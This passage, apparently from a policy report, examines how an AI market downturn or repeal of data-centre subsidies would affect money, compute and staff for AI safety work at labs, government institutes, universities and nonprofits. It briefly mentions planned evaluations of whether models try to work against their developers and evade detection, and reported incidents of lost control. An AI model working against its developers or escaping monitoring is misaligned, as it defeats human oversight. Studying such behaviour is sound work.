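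Even with full records, small effects would be hard to detect. Suppose testing times typically vary by 30 days from one model to another, and researchers have 20 releases from before a funding shock and 20 from after. They could not reliably distinguish a drop in average testing time of less than about 19 days from chance. Rose's results were imprecise even with 726 yearly airline records.

Public reports are also a biased sample. A lab has good reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety, but the news that OpenAI had shortened its tests came from unnamed people. Counting announced delays and leaked complaints would probably make labs look more careful than they are. Regulators could reduce this bias by requiring labs to record the same types of dates and testing resources for every major model, including those they never release.

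## Would a cutback leave safety work without money or computing power?

Safety work costs far less than data centres, and a government or company can stop funding it much faster. Teams inside AI firms, government institutes, university researchers and nonprofits do most of it. Repealing data-centre tax breaks would take nothing directly from any of them. Repeal could still hurt them if firms cut research to save money, if donors' AI shares lost value, or if legislators looking for savings also cut public research. But the best-documented losses so far happened while the industry was growing, so safety work can run short of money and compute even without a cutback.

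### Teams inside AI firms

In-house teams can study models before release and use the company's own chips, but they depend entirely on managers who could give those chips to someone else.

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never got close to that. OpenAI reset the team's compute budget every quarter and routinely refused its requests for extra chips between resets. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

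OpenAI never defined the promise clearly. One of Kahn's sources said the team didn't know whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The table shows how much the difference matters if OpenAI's total compute doubled every year.

| What the promise meant, as a share of July 2023 compute | Team's share of all compute, first year | Team's share of all compute, four years |
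|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 5.3% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 1.3% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 1.3% |

Because the promise covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, even the most generous reading of it falls to about a twentieth of the total. A share of 1 to 2 percent fits only the last reading, and OpenAI closed the team long before the year when it would have caught up.

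The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman and lost his influence inside the company. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

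Altman reaffirmed the 20 percent figure that August but applied it to safety measures in general, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This broader commitment is easier to meet, because a company can count testing it would have done anyway.

AI firms have put more into safety since the security failures of summer 2026. OpenAI will pay the whole cost of its new monitoring rather than bill customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security and has postponed training its next model from November to January.

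These are management decisions, and managers can reverse them. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* describes how Anthropic in February dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's research, who said that work outside the central teams had become "increasingly political". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this and said that long-term research still received most of the company's compute. But long-term research includes much more than safety.

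A small team is vulnerable even to a small cutback. Suppose a lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and has to cut its total compute by 5 percent, roughly what the earlier estimates imply if every state sales tax exemption ended. Safety research would lose 5 percent of its compute if every team were cut by the same percentage, but it could lose all of it if managers protected products and training.

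### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The country's science and technology department planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). With 2 percent annual inflation, the last payment would buy 16 percent less than the first. The department also said it might move money between programmes, so its figures were only a guide.

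In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends this evenly over the last three years of the plan, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

Other British programmes rely partly on AI firms. The Alignment Project, which AISI leads, has £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of this, or about a fifth, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A new laboratory for detecting biological threats will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Credits can't pay salaries and would be worth little if the companies reduced access.

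The US equivalent, on its third name in three years, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Amazon currently spends that much on capital investment every 24 minutes. A loan from a government technology fund raises the centre's funding this year to about $15 million.

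CAISI's basic budget has not been its main problem in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre still had no permanent head by November. The administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics worry that he could influence its findings.

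Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that the US centre found. The centre may have reported some privately, but outsiders can't use those findings.

### University researchers and public computers

Academic safety researchers share public computers with many other scientists. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, Britain plans a twentyfold expansion of its AI Research Resource, a network of public AI supercomputers. Less than a year before announcing this, it had shelved both the Edinburgh supercomputer and £500 million for the same network.

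The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. It gives academics time on government supercomputers, along with chips and cloud services donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run the programme over the longer term. The same year, the White House proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of that cut. A slump could threaten both sources of computing power, since companies might donate less just as tax revenue fell.

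For universities, keeping researchers may be harder than finding chips. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, puts median pay for US professors of economics, philosophy and political science at $80,000 to $124,000, while a junior research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. AI firms also offer access to unreleased models. A cutback could help universities that had the money to hire, because they could recruit people whom AI firms laid off.

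### Nonprofits and their donors

Some of the largest charitable funds connected with AI hold shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had a stake worth $130 billion in October 2025. In March 2026 it pledged to give away $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), though much of this is for health research and for dealing with AI's effects on jobs and children. Its spending fell from $51 million to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit business, but most of that drop was probably due to research moving into the company rather than ending.

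Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic has promised 5 percent of its shares to a new public benefit fund. At the company's $2 trillion peak on its first day of trading, that stake would have been worth $100 billion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was worth about $1.3 trillion less than two weeks later, when the stake would have been worth about $65 billion. The shares rebounded in early December. Such swings are a problem for a small nonprofit waiting for next year's grant, even if a fund with an indefinite life can ignore them.

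The clearest example of a donor failing to pay is the FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other causes with money from the founders of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

### What stranded work looks like

Safety work is stranded when it loses the money, compute or access it needs to be useful, as when an evaluation stops halfway. In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work with its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for Apollo, which is sending six people for four months. OpenAI supplies the compute for the first stage. Apollo plans one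 report on whether training encourages models to work against their developers, and another on whether models have tried to do so and would get caught. If the project ended after the first report, outsiders would not learn whether models had tried to work against their developers.

Evaluators can also lose access even if they keep their funding. The Associated Press notes that AI firms can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. The US centre's testing agreements are also voluntary. In May, the Commerce Department removed a description of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

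Monitoring is different because it has to continue for as long as people use a model. If a firm turns monitoring off to save compute, the model keeps working and customers may notice nothing. The firm would have no monitoring record of what the model did during that time, even if it later restored the budget.

Once a team breaks up, more money may not restore it quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the long-term safety of very capable AI, about 16 remained. Some people who leave continue this work elsewhere, but they can't take the company's unreleased models with them.

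### Three views of a downturn

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that many safety donors own AI shares. He says a crash would probably hit their other investments too, and some might lose half their wealth. He expects funding to tighten noticeably, though probably less than it did in 2023, after the crypto crash. He also worries that people who had warned about powerful AI would look foolish, making new laws harder to pass. He thinks slower AI progress would partly make up for this by giving everyone more time.

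In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht is less worried about money. He expects the leading AI developers to survive a crash because firms have already committed most of the spending on compute for the next few years. But many experts earned politicians' trust by predicting faster progress than others, and a crash would seem to prove them wrong even if the technology kept improving. Opponents could then dismiss serious safety proposals, and populist measures might take their place. Leicht advises exposed advocates to stay quiet for a while, since arguing about what they really predicted would only remind people of it.

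Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns to restrict AI companies, sees a crash as an opportunity. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that labs short of money would have less political influence and that public anger about waste and harm would grow. Ellen wants to be ready to push for limits on compute, stronger worker protections and product liability. Ellen expects the public to ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash, so the plan relies on artists, environmentalists, workers and others who already oppose the industry.

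All three therefore expect a crash to damage the credibility of people who warn about very capable AI. They disagree about what would happen next, which depends largely on whether AI companies would lose more political influence than their critics would.

Events in 2026 give some reason to think that safety advocates would keep more credibility than Todd and Leicht feared. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn, but concern about safety grew. California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of lost control, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing. Politicians can now consider actual security failures as well as forecasts. But the fall in share prices was a much milder test than a collapse in demand would be.

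### Would idle chips help safety researchers?

A slump could make compute much cheaper. In the earlier example of a 1-gigawatt data centre, electricity accounts for $0.6 billion of the $9.6 billion yearly cost, and almost all the rest pays for equipment and buildings the owner already has. An owner with no customers would do better to rent out the chips at any price above their running cost than to leave them idle. Leaving aside staff and repairs, the price could in theory fall by up to 94 percent.

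Cheap chips only help researchers who still have money for everything else. A project can continue at full size if:

compute's share of the budget × fall in the price of compute ≥ fall in income

Suppose donations fall by half and compute becomes 70 percent cheaper. A project that spends 80 percent of its budget on compute can carry on, because it saves 56 percent of its original budget. One that spends 30 percent on compute saves only 21 percent and has to shrink. It would have to shrink even if compute were free, because its other costs are 70 percent of the original budget and only half of that budget remains. A slump would therefore hurt work that mostly needs skilled people, such as studying how companies use AI or checking their safety claims, more than experiments that train many models.

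OpenAI's restriction of a new model, Astra, in August gives some evidence about what firms do with spare chips. After signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI moved it into more secure systems, and Astra's chip use fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Other models' chip use rose by 17.2 percent, taking up about 85 percent of the freed chips, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

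That happened during a boom, when other projects were waiting for chips. Many more chips would probably stand idle in a slump. But even then, a lab that had to pay for compute under a long contract might use it to train models instead of lending it to safety researchers.

Cheap compute could also help researchers make AI more capable. Ellen worries that people with spare chips and no pressure to release products would invent more efficient kinds of AI. Safety researchers outside the labs could use the chips to study models that anyone can download, but they would still need permission to examine the most advanced private ones.

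### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Multi-year grants let an organisation hire people and finish long studies. These grants protect the organisation better if the donor pays in advance, or at least sells enough shares to cover the promised money. A foundation can also make cuts more gradual by basing its grants on the average value of its shares over several years. Suppose it owns $10 billion of AI shares and gives away 5 percent of their value each year. If the shares halve in value and stay there, its annual grants fall from $500 million to $250 million at once. With a three-year average, the grants fall to $417 million, then $333 million, and reach $250 million only in the third year. This example ignores the shares the foundation sells to pay the grants.

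The objection to five-year grants is that safety research changes quickly, so they could keep paying for tests that no longer suit current models. Some donors also keep AI shares so that they will have more to give if AI advances quickly and the danger grows. Holding two years of grants in cash would protect recipients while keeping most of that benefit.

Reserved computing time protects researchers from losing chips to better-paying users. The UK government has promised the AI Security Institute guaranteed access to dedicated compute. The Superalignment case shows that such promises need to be precise. They should state the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and a date for each part, and someone outside the research managers' control should check that they are kept. A fixed amount protects researchers better in a cutback, but a share of total compute keeps pace with growth, so a firm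 could promise whichever is larger. Reserved chips may sit idle between experiments, which is wasteful when compute is scarce, but other users could borrow them if they agreed to stop when safety researchers needed them.

Governments could also require firms that receive subsidies to pay for safety work. Georgia, Virginia and Ohio together gave up about $6 billion a year through sales tax exemptions for data centres, according to their latest figures. One percent of that would be $60 million, six times CAISI's annual budget. Britain is already planning tests for strategic data centres that include their contribution to communities and the economy, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), and it could add safety to those tests.

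But safety funding that depended on a subsidy would end with the subsidy, when it might be needed most. A firm could also relabel ordinary product testing as safety spending. A developer that only owns buildings has no models to test, so the state would have to collect the money and pass it to an independent body. A permanent fee on large users of compute would continue after the subsidy ended, although its revenue would still fall if the industry shrank.

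A legal duty to test models might last longer than a promise to fund testing. The bill that would write the US centre into law would authorise $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre eventually needs about $100 million. Congress would still have to provide the money each year. A broader draft that he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan would make leading AI firms hire licensed auditors, so testing would continue even if public funding fell. But firms would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.
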